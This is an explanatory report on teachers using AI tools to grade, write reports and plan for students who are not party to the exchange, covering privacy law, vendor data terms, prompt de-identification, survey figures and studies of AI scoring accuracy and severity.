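# AI in teacher-facing classroom tools: decisions about students who are not in the conversation

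## What happens when a teacher asks an AI about a student

Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, teachers have used large language models, programs that generate text in reply to written requests, for part of their paperwork. Most of that work is lesson plans and worksheets, but some of it concerns particular students. A teacher may ask for a grade on an essay, a comment for a school report, an email to a parent, a plan for handling a child's outbursts, or an opinion on whether a student has cheated. The software may be a general chatbot or a school product such as MagicSchool. In either case it is a teacher-facing tool, meaning that the teacher operates it. The affected student, whom the grade or text is about, takes no part in the exchange.

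### One essay and the parties around it

Suppose an English teacher has thirty essays on *Macbeth* to return by Monday. She pastes one into a chatbot with her marking rubric and adds that its author, Daniel, is capable but lazy and has an IEP for dyslexia (an individualized education program, the legally binding US plan for a student with a disability). She asks for a mark out of 20 and a short comment. Within seconds, the chatbot returns a 13 and three sentences that praise Daniel's choice of quotations and urge him to put in more effort. She changes one word, copies the mark and comment into the gradebook, and pastes in the next essay.

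*Analyzing Human-AI Interactions*, by Leiva, Ribeiro and colleagues, studied more than 150,000 prompts that about 4,400 teachers wrote in October 2024 on SchoolAI, an American education platform. Conversations with SchoolAI's Essay Grading Assistant had a median of 10 teacher messages, unusually many for the platform, probably because teachers sent at least one message per student.

| Party | What it has to go on | What it can change |
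|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Daniel, his earlier work, the prompt and the reply | The prompt, the choice of tool, the final mark |
| School or district | The tools it has approved; seldom the individual chats | Policy, training, contracts |
| Tool vendor, if there is one | Its own instructions to the model, its usage logs | Those instructions, the choice of model, the screen the teacher sees |
| Model developer | How it trained the model, broad patterns of use | The model itself, the terms of use |
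| Model | The text of the prompt and any attached files | The wording of the reply, including a caveat or a question back |
| Daniel | His work and his circumstances; later, the mark and comment | Nothing during the exchange |
| Parents | Whatever reaches home | Nothing during the exchange; later they can question the school |

### From prompt to score

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the reply is complete. Developers set the network's billions of internal numbers beforehand by training it on a vast body of text, then on examples and ratings of good replies.

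The network generates a mark the same way it generates any other word. It might give 13 a probability of 45%, 14 a probability of 30%, 12 a probability of 15% and 15 a probability of 10% (the figures are invented). If the software draws at random in these proportions, two runs on the same essay agree with a probability of 0.45² + 0.30² + 0.15² + 0.10², or about 0.33, so they give Daniel different marks about two times in three.

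A vendor can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature until the model always picks the most probable token. Daniel then gets a 13 on nearly every run, which makes the mark repeatable but no more accurate. Some variation remains because tiny rounding differences on busy servers can change which token is picked when two are almost equally probable. Rewording the prompt or changing the model version shifts the probabilities themselves. Many current models also write out their reasoning before giving the mark, going through the rubric point by point. That can help, but the same process generates the reasoning, and an early phrase like "weak structure" makes a low mark more probable.

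The model's calculation uses every token in the prompt, including "lazy", and no separate part of the model scores the essay without the teacher's remark. Researchers can test whether such a remark changes the mark by varying the remark and keeping the essay the same. It is easier to tell where the comment's advice about effort came from. Nothing in an essay shows how hard its author worked, so the advice almost certainly came from the teacher's remark.

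School products add the vendor's instructions to the teacher's text and send both to a general model. The teacher usually does not see these instructions, which might tell the model to follow the rubric line by line or to write for a 14-year-old. In 2024, SchoolAI offered one all-purpose assistant and nine for special tasks. According to Leiva and colleagues, the platform routed each task to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so a teacher could not assume that one model had marked the whole class. Most teachers stayed with the all-purpose assistant, and no more than 12% used any one of the special ones.

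Anthropic built Claude for Teachers, a 2026 product, around its own model, adding ready-made teaching skills, a link to the academic standards of all 50 US states and separate privacy terms. The product can also repeat a task on a schedule, such as going through the day's exit tickets (short answers that students hand in at the end of a lesson) at four every afternoon, so the teacher too may be absent when the model processes students' work. The launch announcement originally included examples of analysing student data. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote them to use de-identified data and explained that using identifiable student information requires authorization from the school or district, a requirement that a teacher who signs up alone may easily miss.

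Some teachers have AI tools they never chose. Drawing on a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-liberties nonprofit, *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports that 24% of teachers had AI added automatically to a product they already used.

### What the student's absence means

Daniel does not know that the exchange took place, and many educators think he does not need to. In spring 2024, the EdWeek Research Center surveyed 1,183 US teachers, principals and district leaders. *Should Teachers Disclose When They Use AI?* (Langreo, 2024) reported that 80% saw no need to tell students or parents about using AI in lesson planning, and that most said the same of building assessments and tracking student behaviour. For grading and feedback, the figure was 48%, according to Edutopia. One Louisiana teacher argued that parents do not know which websites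 she uses to make her materials either. Her argument is fair for a worksheet, but a mark is different because it is a judgement about a particular child.

Daniel doesn't know that the model is being asked about him, so he cannot supply what the prompt left out. Perhaps the essay breaks off because he lost twenty minutes to a fire drill, or its odd order follows a template that another teacher insisted on. His own teacher might have remembered these details, but the model has only the text.

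Nobody asked the student or his parents for consent. Laird and colleagues found that 72% of parents and 43% of teachers thought parents should be able to opt their child out of classroom AI tools before teachers use them. Among students, 31% worried that an AI tool would treat them unfairly, as did 39% of those with an IEP or a 504 plan (US plans for services or accommodations for a disability).

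If Daniel thinks the 13 is wrong, the number is often all he has to contest. The prompt containing the word "lazy" is in his teacher's chat history, and she may be able to delete it.

Teachers have always judged students in their absence, when marking essays at home, discussing students with colleagues and writing references that the students never read. Teachers also get tired and have favourites, and a private impression that a student is lazy can lower a mark even when no software is involved. A fair assessment compares AI with these teachers rather than ideal ones.

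One difference AI makes is scale, because many teachers can use the same model and share its errors. Suppose each of Daniel's seven teachers independently marks his writing too high or too low, typically by 2 marks. Across seven subjects these errors partly cancel, and the typical error in his average is 2/√7, about 0.8 of a mark. If all seven use one model that scores his kind of writing 2 marks low, his average is 2 marks low. The same happens to students who write like him in every other school that uses the model. This scenario is plausible because teachers cluster on a few products. *From novelty to normal* (Wespieser, 2026) reports that general tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot dominate in English schools, even among frequent users.

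Using AI to mark work also changes how marks are explained. When Daniel asks why he got a 13, his teacher's answer may be evasive, but she can reread the essay, recall what she thought and change her mind. A chatbot asked the same question generates new text. This explanation may be sensible, but it isn't a record of the calculation that produced the mark, and another run might have justified a 14 just as fluently. Marks may also drift halfway through the school year, although the teacher has changed nothing, because a vendor has rewritten the chatbot's instructions or a developer has replaced the model.

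### How common it is

More teachers use AI to communicate with parents or write reports than to grade. Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) polled 545 US schoolteachers between 27 April and 5 May 2026, with a margin of error of 5 points, and found that 62% had used AI for their work. Of those 339 users, 41% had used it for communicating with parents or writing reports (about 25% of all teachers surveyed), 40% for custom learning plans, and 15% for grading or written feedback (about 9% of all teachers surveyed).

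British figures are similar. YouGov polled 1,033 UK teachers for the trade show Bett, in the second half of June 2026 according to Bett Brasil (2026). Government Technology's *Third of teachers say AI has not reduced their hours* reports that 80% used AI and that, of those users, 39% wrote pupil reports with it, 39% drafted letters and emails to parents, and 8% marked or graded. Report writing is especially common among primary teachers, at 55% according to Wespieser, who draws on polls from late 2025.

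The stakes are higher with plans for students with disabilities. Laird and colleagues found that 57% of 275 licensed special education teachers had used AI to help with IEPs or 504 plans in 2024–25, up from 39% the year before, though the question had changed slightly. Fifteen percent had used it to write an entire plan.

Published figures for grading with AI range from 4% to 46%. Much of the spread disappears when all the figures are calculated on the same base. Two more surveys help here: the National Education Union's *State of education*, a poll of its members in England, and TALIS, the international teacher survey behind the OECD's *Teaching for today's world*.

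| Source | Date and sample | Reported share using AI to grade | Approximate share of all teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | Spring 2026, 545 US teachers | 15% of users | 9% |
| Government Technology | June 2026, 1,033 UK teachers | 8% of users | 6% |
| National Education Union | February 2026, 9,408 teachers in England | 7% of all | 7% |
| OECD | 2024, international average | A quarter of users | 8% |
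| Laird and colleagues | School year 2024–25, 806 US teachers | 45% of all | 45% |
| Wespieser | Late 2025, 8,000 to 10,000 teachers in England | 46% of users | 40% |

Four surveys put the share of teachers who use AI for grading between 6% and 9%. Wording probably explains most of the 45% reported by Laird and colleagues, who gave teachers a list of ways AI can be used in class and asked whether each had been used in theirs. "Grading tools" on such a list can include software that scores quizzes automatically. Ipsos instead asked what teachers had used AI tools to help them with. Wespieser's 46% is harder to explain, but it deserves little weight because Wespieser calls this use "more limited in depth", leaves it out of the summary and concludes that most AI use lies outside marking. The 4% comes from a poll of 11,500 educators by the teaching-materials marketplace TPT. The shares in THE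 Journal's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* (2026) add up to less than 100%, which suggests that respondents named only their main use, and few teachers would name grading as theirs.

Figures for teachers' use of AI also vary by date and country. *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals* cites a survey in which nearly one in five US teachers used AI for teaching in autumn 2023, though Kaufman, Woo and colleagues warned in the paper that measurement problems made the true level hard to know. In EdWeek's polls, the share of teachers who used AI "at least a little" rose from 34% in December 2023 to 61% by July 2025, according to Langreo (2026) in *Teachers Say Lack of AI Guidance Is a Major Problem*. The OECD found that about three quarters of teachers in Singapore used AI in their work in 2024, compared with fewer than a fifth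 in France and Japan.

Usage logs don't depend on what teachers remember or are willing to admit. Anthropic analysed about 74,000 conversations that people with university email addresses had with its Claude chatbot in May and June 2025. About 7% of them involved assessing students. Anthropic classed 48.9% of the grading-related conversations as automation-heavy, meaning that the user handed the task over instead of working through it with the model. The share was under a quarter for teaching and preparing materials. Yet the 22 Northeastern University staff Anthropic also surveyed rated grading as the task AI did worst. The data leave out schoolteachers, the filter kept only about 1.5% of conversations from those addresses, and the logs don't show whether students received the marks the model gave. The finding still matters for Daniel because, although grading with AI may be rare, teachers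 who do it often delegate the task.

Most schools have not told teachers how they may use AI. In the Ipsos poll, 23% of teachers said their school had a formal policy on teachers' use of AI, and 33% said it had one on students' use. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* (Ash and Senseman, 2026) reports that 58% of the 2,069 US public school teachers Gallup surveyed in February and March 2026 had no guidance, formal or informal, on using AI for grading and feedback. Among those who had some, 54% said it neither encouraged nor discouraged the practice, 36% said it encouraged it, and 10%, or about 4% of all teachers surveyed, said it discouraged it.

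Classroom teachers do not always know their school's rules on AI. Teacher Tapp's *Can you use AI to write reports?*, a poll of English primary schools, found that 27% of headteachers believed their school allowed AI in report writing under specific rules, compared with 11% of classroom teachers.

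## Deciding what student information to give the tool

Before the chatbot returned a 13, Daniel's teacher had picked an account, typed two facts about him and pasted in his essay. She also left the conversation in her chat history. Schools give so little guidance that many teachers make these decisions alone. The choice of account matters most, because it determines who else may read the essay and whether a developer may train a model on it.

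### The account

If she used a personal ChatGPT account, OpenAI may train on Daniel's essay. According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, training is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans, and opting out protects only new conversations. *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data, but the company does not promise to remove all of it. A trained model does not store chats to look up later and is unlikely to repeat a sentence that appeared once in its training data. But developers cannot easily remove one student's essay from a model, so the teacher cannot undo her choice.

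Human reviewers read some chats from personal Gemini accounts. In its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google asks users not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before outside reviewers get them, but this does not remove a student's name from an essay in the chat. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the teacher deletes her own copy.

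School accounts have stricter terms. Google does not train on content from school accounts, or let people review it, without permission. OpenAI says on its help page *ChatGPT for Teachers* that training is off by default in its free product for US schools, and Anthropic rules out training in *Claude for Teachers*. MagicSchool (2026) prohibits its outside AI providers from training on teachers' inputs.

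Deleting a chat usually clears it from the company's systems within 30 days. OpenAI and Anthropic state this period for personal accounts, and ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reports the same for ChatGPT for Teachers.

| Account | Training on chats | Storage | Terms described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus or Pro | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes the chat, then normally up to 30 days | OpenAI |
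| ChatGPT for Teachers | Off by default | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days, legal duties aside | ConductAtlas |
| Gemini, personal | Yes, while the Keep Activity setting is on | 18 months by default; reviewed chats up to 3 years | Google |
| Gemini, school | Not without permission | 18 months by default; the school can choose 3 or 36 | Google |
| Claude, personal | If the user allows it | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training | Anthropic |
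| Claude for Teachers | No | Until the teacher deletes the chat; up to 30 days after a district leaves | Anthropic |
| MagicSchool | No | Up to 30 days at the outside AI providers | MagicSchool |

A teacher can sign up for ChatGPT for Teachers or Claude for Teachers without involving her district. Signing up gives her the stricter privacy terms but no authority to share student records. For ChatGPT, she ticks a checkbox to accept OpenAI's *Teacher Access Terms*, under which she guarantees that her school has authorized her to accept them on its behalf. Before she enters identifiable student information into Claude, she still needs the authorization that Anthropic described in August.

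One of OpenAI's conditions is hard to reconcile with how teachers use the product. The terms forbid teachers to use what the chatbot writes about someone in ways that could affect them legally or materially, and give educational decisions as an example, but they also permit assessing learning. A comment on a practice essay is probably fine, but a grade that decides whether a student passes the year looks like a prohibited use. *Bringing ChatGPT for Teachers to more U.S. school districts* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that educators sent 900,000 messages about report cards and progress reports between 1 January and 16 July, and presents them as time saved.

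### What the school has to sign

In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) governs what schools may disclose about students. According to the ACLU (2025), a civil-liberties group, the law applies when a school or agency that receives federal education funds uses personally identifiable information from a student's education record. OpenAI's student data agreement (2025) lists completed academic work, health data, disciplinary status and IEPs among such records. An essay a student has just handed in is a borderline case. The Supreme Court held in *Owasso v. Falvo* (2002) that papers classmates were grading for each other were not yet education records. That ruling would not help Daniel's teacher, because her prompt also disclosed his IEP.

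A school generally needs a parent's consent before it discloses such information. Venzke, in written testimony to a US House committee, counted 16 narrow exceptions. Schools that buy software usually rely on the one for "school officials", which can include a company. OpenAI's agreement repeats the conditions in the federal regulation:

- The company performs a service for which the school would otherwise use its own employees.
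- The school directly controls how the company uses and maintains the records.
- The company obeys federal limits on using the information for other purposes and passing it on.

The company also needs a legitimate educational interest in the data, and the school's annual notice to parents must explain who counts as a school official and what counts as such an interest.

A school cannot supervise an AI company day to day, so it exercises control through a contract. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Data Processing Agreement* (2026) commits the company to processing student data only on the customer's instructions and to reporting a security breach within 48 hours. A teacher's personal account has no such contract. If model training is turned on, the company also uses the essay for its own purposes, which is hard to reconcile with the exception.

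FERPA binds schools, not vendors, so a company's claim to be "FERPA-compliant" means little. Amelia Vance of the Public Interest Privacy Center made this point in *Anthropic Launches Claude for Teachers. Why Some Critics Are Concerned* (Langreo, 2026). She added that the district has to tell the company which exception it relies on to share student information, and that teachers can very rarely consent to the sharing themselves. Under Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, however, a teacher who signs up alone is the customer, and so guarantees having the authority to name Anthropic a school official. In the same article, Mark Racine, a former technology leader for Boston's schools, criticized Anthropic for bypassing the district staff who vet such tools.

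The US children's privacy rule, COPPA, covers online services that collect personal information from children under 13. It usually does not apply to a teacher's prompt, because the information comes from an adult, but it does apply when young students type into a product themselves. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) amended the rule in 2025. As Dunham explains on the blog of the vendor SchoolAI, companies now need separate parental consent to share children's data with third parties, though schools can still authorize collection for educational purposes. Companies do not need separate consent for sharing that is integral to the service, but the FTC has said that sharing data to train AI is not integral.

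Under the GDPR and its UK counterpart, a school needs a lawful basis for every use of personal data, whether or not it discloses the data to anyone. State schools mostly rely on their public task rather than consent, since parents can hardly refuse freely when the school has power over them. Information about health, ethnicity or religion is special category data, which a school may use only if it also meets a further condition, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest defined in law. A school could therefore have a lawful basis for running Daniel's essay through an AI tool but not for entering a diagnosis. It must also limit the data to what the purpose requires.

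England's Department for Education advises schools to keep personal data out of AI tools where they can. *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) and data protection in schools* gives the example of an administrator who wants to email a parent about a child's behaviour. The administrator enters notes without personal data into a free tool, then adds the pupil's name and class to the finished email. Staff who want to enter pupils' data should first ask the school's data protection officer or IT lead, and the school must ensure that the tool does not train on the data. The department's standards for AI products, published in *Generative AI* and updated in January 2026, include a part on privacy. According to its page *Data protection in schools*, the department is also consulting on a certification scheme for products.

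| | US public school | School in England |
|---|---|---|
| Signs the data agreement with the vendor | District | School or academy trust |
| Tells families | District, in its annual FERPA notice | School, in its privacy notice |
| Approves the tool for student data | District | School, with advice from its data protection officer |
| Teacher | Uses the approved account and follows its limits | Uses the approved account and follows its limits |
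| Parents | Sign only if the district relies on consent | Sign only if the school relies on consent |

Districts do not always have to negotiate these agreements from scratch. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a standard agreement that districts in 16 states can adopt. Microsoft accepted broader obligations the next month, according to *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026). Its agreement with a training academy founded by the American Federation of Teachers allows audits and legal enforcement, and covers existing contracts from 1 November. Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet* lists ten enforceable protections, including a ban on training AI on student or educator data, with a narrow exception for safety and security. Microsoft may still use de-identified data about how people use its products to improve them.

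### Why deleting the name is often not enough

Under FERPA, identifiable information includes names, indirect identifiers, and any other information that, alone or in combination, points to a student (Student Privacy Compass, 2025). Information meets the legal test if a reasonable person in the school community, without personal knowledge of the circumstances, could use it to identify the student with reasonable certainty. The GDPR also treats data as personal if someone can reasonably link them back to an individual.

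Take a science teacher with five seventh-grade classes of 28. One boy in her third-period class has Tourette syndrome, a condition that causes involuntary movements and sounds. She writes this prompt:

> A boy in my third-period class has Tourette syndrome. His parents are separating and he was suspended in October. He shouts out and leaves his seat near the end of long writing tasks, and the others laugh. What should I do?

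The prompt doesn't include the student's name, but the teacher's account includes her name and school email address, and ChatGPT for Teachers also asks for her subjects and grade levels during sign-up. Those details narrow the possibilities to her 140 students. "Third-period" narrows them to 28, "boy" to about 14, and "Tourette syndrome" to one. Deleting the class period and the boy's sex would barely help, since well under 1% of children have Tourette syndrome and he may be the only one of the 140 who does.

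An engineer at the AI company would probably not know who he is, but a colleague who saw the chat or a classmate who glanced at the teacher's screen would, and would also learn about the suspension and his parents' separation. Lawyers could argue over whether classmates who hear his tics every day have "personal knowledge" in the legal sense, but a teacher should assume that the prompt identifies him.

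She can improve it by asking what each fact does for the answer.

| Fact | What the advice needs | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Boy, third period | Nothing | Drop |
| Parents' separation, suspension | Nothing, for help with a writing task | Drop |
| Tourette syndrome | That the sounds are involuntary | Replace with that |
| Shouting and leaving his seat late in long tasks | When the difficulty occurs | Keep, with timings |
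| Laughter | That other students make it worse | Keep |

The new prompt might read:

> A middle school student makes involuntary sounds and leaves their seat during the last ten minutes of a 30-minute writing task. Classmates laugh. Do not suggest punishments or rewards for stopping the sounds. Suggest five changes to the task or routine that I could use with the whole class.

The rewrite protects the boy's private circumstances better than his identity. A classmate who read it could probably still guess who it was about, but would learn little that the class has not already seen. If the teacher is using an account that her school has not authorized, she should leave the student out altogether. She could ask what helps students with Tourette syndrome during long writing tasks and adapt the answer herself.

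The same method shortens the prompt about Daniel. To mark his *Macbeth* essay, the tool needs the essay and the rubric. If his IEP entitles him to marking that ignores spelling, the teacher can write "do not deduct marks for spelling" without mentioning dyslexia. The teacher can also leave out "lazy", because it adds nothing about the essay and such labels can change the feedback.

### Attached documents

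An attached essay can identify a student even if the teacher keeps identifying details out of the prompt. The student's name is often in the header and file name, and sometimes in the file's hidden properties or comments. Pasting only the body text removes most of this, but leaves whatever the student wrote about their own life. Models can also infer some traits from the writing itself.

Sparks describes how an AI tool might combine two teachers' uploads to work out a student's identity, disability and family situation. One teacher uploads a student's essay that recounts a family fight on holiday in Maine and shows signs of dyslexia. Another asks for a supportive letter to a child whose parents decided to divorce straight after a trip to Maine. Sparks reports that AI models can often re-identify people in anonymized data by cross-referencing such clues, but that nobody has tested this on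 student data. The example works only if one system can see both teachers' chats, which many school accounts prevent.

Some school products try to remove sensitive details automatically. Chalkbeat's *AI tools and student data* (2024) reported that Khanmigo and MagicSchool both warned teachers against disclosing personal data and tried to detect and delete any that they entered. Tobin's *Your questions about MagicSchool AI data privacy, answered* (2025) goes further and claims that identifiable information never leaves MagicSchool's platform. A filter can catch a name or a phone number fairly reliably, but it may miss a mention of a family fight in Maine because it looks like ordinary prose. MagicSchool can also fetch submissions from Google Classroom at the teacher's request, so she may have no convenient chance to remove sensitive details first.

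Uploading larger files carries more risk and brings less benefit. In *Claude for Teachers Is Free for a Year, but I Have Questions*, Reimers objected to Anthropic's original example of a teacher uploading a roster with diagnostic data, attendance records and notes. A full IEP combines a student's name with evaluations and details of their disability, but a teacher adapting a worksheet may need only one line, such as "give instructions one step at a time".

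### What remains afterwards

As long as the conversation stays in the teacher's history, other people may be able to read it. A district that manages Claude for Teachers can turn on a feature that lets its main administrator read or delete any member's chats. OpenAI gives authorized employees access to chats for engineering support, abuse investigations and legal compliance. It also gives access to outside contractors who review chats for misuse.

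Vendors' promises to delete data can have exceptions. In 2025, a court order in the New York Times's copyright suit required OpenAI to preserve even consumer chats that users had deleted, though the court excluded ChatGPT Enterprise. Vendors can also contradict themselves. Tobin wrote that MagicSchool's AI providers must delete data immediately after processing, and MagicSchool makes the same commitment on its responsible AI page. But its March 2026 privacy policy allows the providers up to 30 days. A promise may also depend on which model the vendor uses. In June 2026, Anthropic changed the terms that apply when customers with zero-retention arrangements use its Mythos-class models. A district should get the retention period written into its contract.

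A large breach at PowerSchool, which runs record systems for thousands of school districts, shows what can happen to stored student records. In December 2024, an intruder used a stolen login to enter a company support portal, and later claimed to have taken data on about 62 million students and 9.5 million teachers. PowerSchool paid a ransom, but extortionists still contacted several districts the following May. Texas sued the company in September 2025. In November, the privacy commissioners of Ontario and Alberta also faulted schools for signing contracts that lacked privacy and security terms and for failing to limit the company's remote access.

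In December 2025 the FTC took action against another school vendor, Illuminate Education, over a 2021 breach that exposed data on about 10 million students. The intruder had used the login of an employee who had left more than three years earlier. The FTC's proposed order required Illuminate to delete data it no longer needed.

Neither breach came through a teacher's use of AI. No well-documented case, including from 2026, shows harm to a student that began with a teacher's prompt. Anthropic corrected risky advice in its launch examples in August, but no known leak preceded the correction. However, students seldom know about teachers' prompts, so they would struggle to trace a leak to one. The breaches are better evidence of what happens when companies keep sensitive records for years than of how often chats leak.

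### Privacy against useful answers

Teachers get conflicting advice about how much student information to give the tool. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants*, a risk assessment by a US nonprofit that reviews technology for children, recommends telling the tool about students' learning needs and challenges, but also setting clear limits on what student information teachers share. It advises against using AI for IEPs, 504 plans, behaviour intervention plans and progress reports, because these draw on many sources over a long time and the tools work from limited information. Common Sense Media (2025) warned when it announced the findings in August that plans written without comprehensive data can affect a student's whole path through school.

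Teachers have good reason to share more detail about a student. A plan based on three vague sentences may recommend group work for a student who panics in groups, and the student suffers for the mistake. Withholding details also seems less important once a district has a contract that bans training on student data and limits access to it. But the student has not agreed to the disclosure, and a contract cannot undo a leak. An irrelevant detail can also make the answer worse.

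For everyday tasks, protecting a student's privacy and getting a useful answer conflict less than they seem to, because the useful details are mostly about what the student can do, what goes wrong and when, rather than names, diagnoses or family history. A teacher can start with a short prompt that leaves out identifying details, and add a fact only if the answer misses something important, or correct the answer by hand.

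Leaving out a student's history does not work for a behaviour intervention plan or an IEP, because the plan is often about that history. MagicSchool asks users of its free and Plus versions not to enter health information, so a teacher using them can say little about a disability. She should enter that history only in a tool that her district has approved for such records. Without one, she can still ask general questions about techniques and write the plan herself.

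## Scoring student work accurately and consistently

Trimming the prompt well protects Daniel's privacy, but the 13 may still be the wrong mark. How far his teacher can rely on it depends on three properties. Agreement is how closely AI scores match those of human graders on the same work. Consistency is how closely an AI's scores match its own when it grades the same work again. Severity is a grader's tendency to score higher or lower than a reference, regardless of how it ranks the work. Researchers mostly report agreement, often with a statistic that hides severity.

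### Agreement, consistency and severity

Suppose a teacher and two AI models each give the same five essays a mark out of 20, where 10 is a pass (the marks are invented).

| Essay | Teacher | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 11 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 14 | 11 | 17 |
| 5 | 16 | 13 | 13 |
| Average | 12 | 9 | 12 |

Model A ranks the essays as the teacher does but gives each one 3 marks fewer, so it fails essays 2 and 3, which the teacher passed. Model B has the right average but is off by 3 marks on four essays, some too high and some too low. It wrongly passes essay 1 and wrongly fails essay 2. Each model gets two of the five pass/fail results wrong, but the teacher can correct model A by adding 3 to every mark, while no single adjustment would correct model B.

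Correlation measures whether two graders' marks rise and fall together. If x and y are the two marks for an essay, and x̄ and ȳ are each grader's average, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

A correlation of 1 means that the marks lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The formula uses only each mark's distance from that grader's average, so a constant penalty of 3 marks does not affect the correlation. Model A has a correlation of 1 with the teacher's marks, and model B has a correlation of 28/√(40 × 52), or 0.61.

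Quadratically weighted kappa looks at the size of each disagreement and compares it with chance:

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

Here k is the number of possible scores, and Oᵢⱼ is the share of essays that got score i from one grader and score j from the other. Eᵢⱼ is the share that would get those two scores if each grader gave out the same scores in random order. The weight w makes a 3-point gap count nine times as much as a 1-point gap. Kappa is 1 when the graders' scores are identical and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

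All of model A's gaps are 3 marks, so its average squared gap is 9. Pairing its marks with the teacher's at random gives an average squared gap of 25. The (k − 1)² cancels, so κ = 1 − 9/25 = 0.64. For model B, κ = 1 − 7.2/18.4 = 0.61. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as good agreement, so both models would qualify as good graders. Severity lowers kappa, but the teacher cannot tell from a kappa of 0.64 that severity is the problem.

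A model can score consistently without scoring accurately. If model A gives the same five marks tomorrow, it is perfectly consistent but still 3 marks too low. Researchers often measure consistency with an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between papers rather than between runs.

Models can differ in severity, as human examiners do. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, had three models each score 996 short science answers three times. All three were highly consistent, and their scores correlated with one another at about .90. Their average scores differed by less than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Yet with the same pass threshold of 3, DeepSeek passed 71% of the answers that the dataset labels correct, while Qianwen passed only 50%. A slight difference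 in severity can therefore change whether students whose work is close to the threshold pass.

### Sunkavalli's audit of twelve models

Agreement between AI and human scores varies so widely across studies that a single figure is of little use. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies from 2022 to August 2025 and found that most reported correlations or kappas between .30 and .80. In one of these studies, Google's Bard had a kappa of −.10 when the prompt described each score range, and .32 when it also included sample essays from low to high. With the same addition, ChatGPT's kappa rose from .14 to .53. Most of the research used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which are now old, and only three studies focused on elementary school students.

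*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026) examined severity and consistency as well as agreement. Sunkavalli, an independent researcher, pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and rules of analysis before collecting the data. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 2,377 essays from two public collections, three times each. The essays included 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. The other 1,400 were English essays that two trained raters had each scored independently. Only eleven models scored the English essays because one became unavailable partway through.

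On the Portuguese essays, the twelve models' scores correlated about equally well with the human scores (.47 to .56), but the models differed widely in severity. On average, Llama 3.3 scored essays 30 points above the human reference, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it. That 219-point gap is equivalent to more than 4 marks out of 20.

In each of the four sets of English essays, the two trained raters' averages differed by no more than 1% of the score range, while the gap between the most lenient and the most severe model was 15% to 33%. Taking the extremes of eleven models exaggerates the contrast, but by a fairer measure of spread, the models still varied in severity 8 to 15 times as much as the raters. All eleven models were harsher than the raters on every set. The best models came closer to human performance in ranking the essays. Across the four sets, the highest correlation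 between a model and one of the raters ranged from .51 to .69, compared with .62 to .77 between the two raters.

New versions of a model changed its severity, and the direction was unpredictable.

| Change of version | Average change in score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
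| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The largest of these shifts would take about 2.7 marks off a score out of 20. If a school's product switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between the autumn and spring essays, a class that wrote equally well both times would appear to have got worse.

Averaging scores over repeated runs made them more consistent but not accurate, because it partly cancels random errors but doesn't correct a model's tendency to score too harshly or too leniently. In the audit, nine of the models reached a common standard of consistency with a single run, and the other three needed two. The models did worse on accuracy, and the best model's typical error was smaller than the typical gap between the two human raters on only one of the four English sets.

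The results did not support several of Sunkavalli's expectations. Sunkavalli expected that correcting for severity would change which models had the highest kappa. Some models did swap places, but the largest swap was .029, far below the .107 that chance could produce. The test was not sensitive enough to rule out small changes in the ranking. Sunkavalli also expected new versions to alter severity without changing agreement with humans, which would make the change hard to notice, but agreement clearly changed too in four of the five cases.

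The audit was inconclusive about halo, the spread of a grader's overall impression into the scores for separate criteria. The registered comparison found slightly more halo in the models than in trained humans, but the models and humans had marked different essays with different rubrics. When Sunkavalli later compared them on the same essays, no model showed more halo than the human rater who showed the most. Requesting the score for each criterion separately roughly halved the effect.

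The human scores for the Portuguese essays are a weak reference. They come from websites that correct practice essays, with one set of scores per essay and no record of who gave them or how many people were involved. A statement such as "Sonnet 4.6 is 189 points too severe" is therefore only as reliable as those websites' marking. The 219-point spread between models is unaffected, because every model scored the same essays and the human scores cancel out when models are compared.

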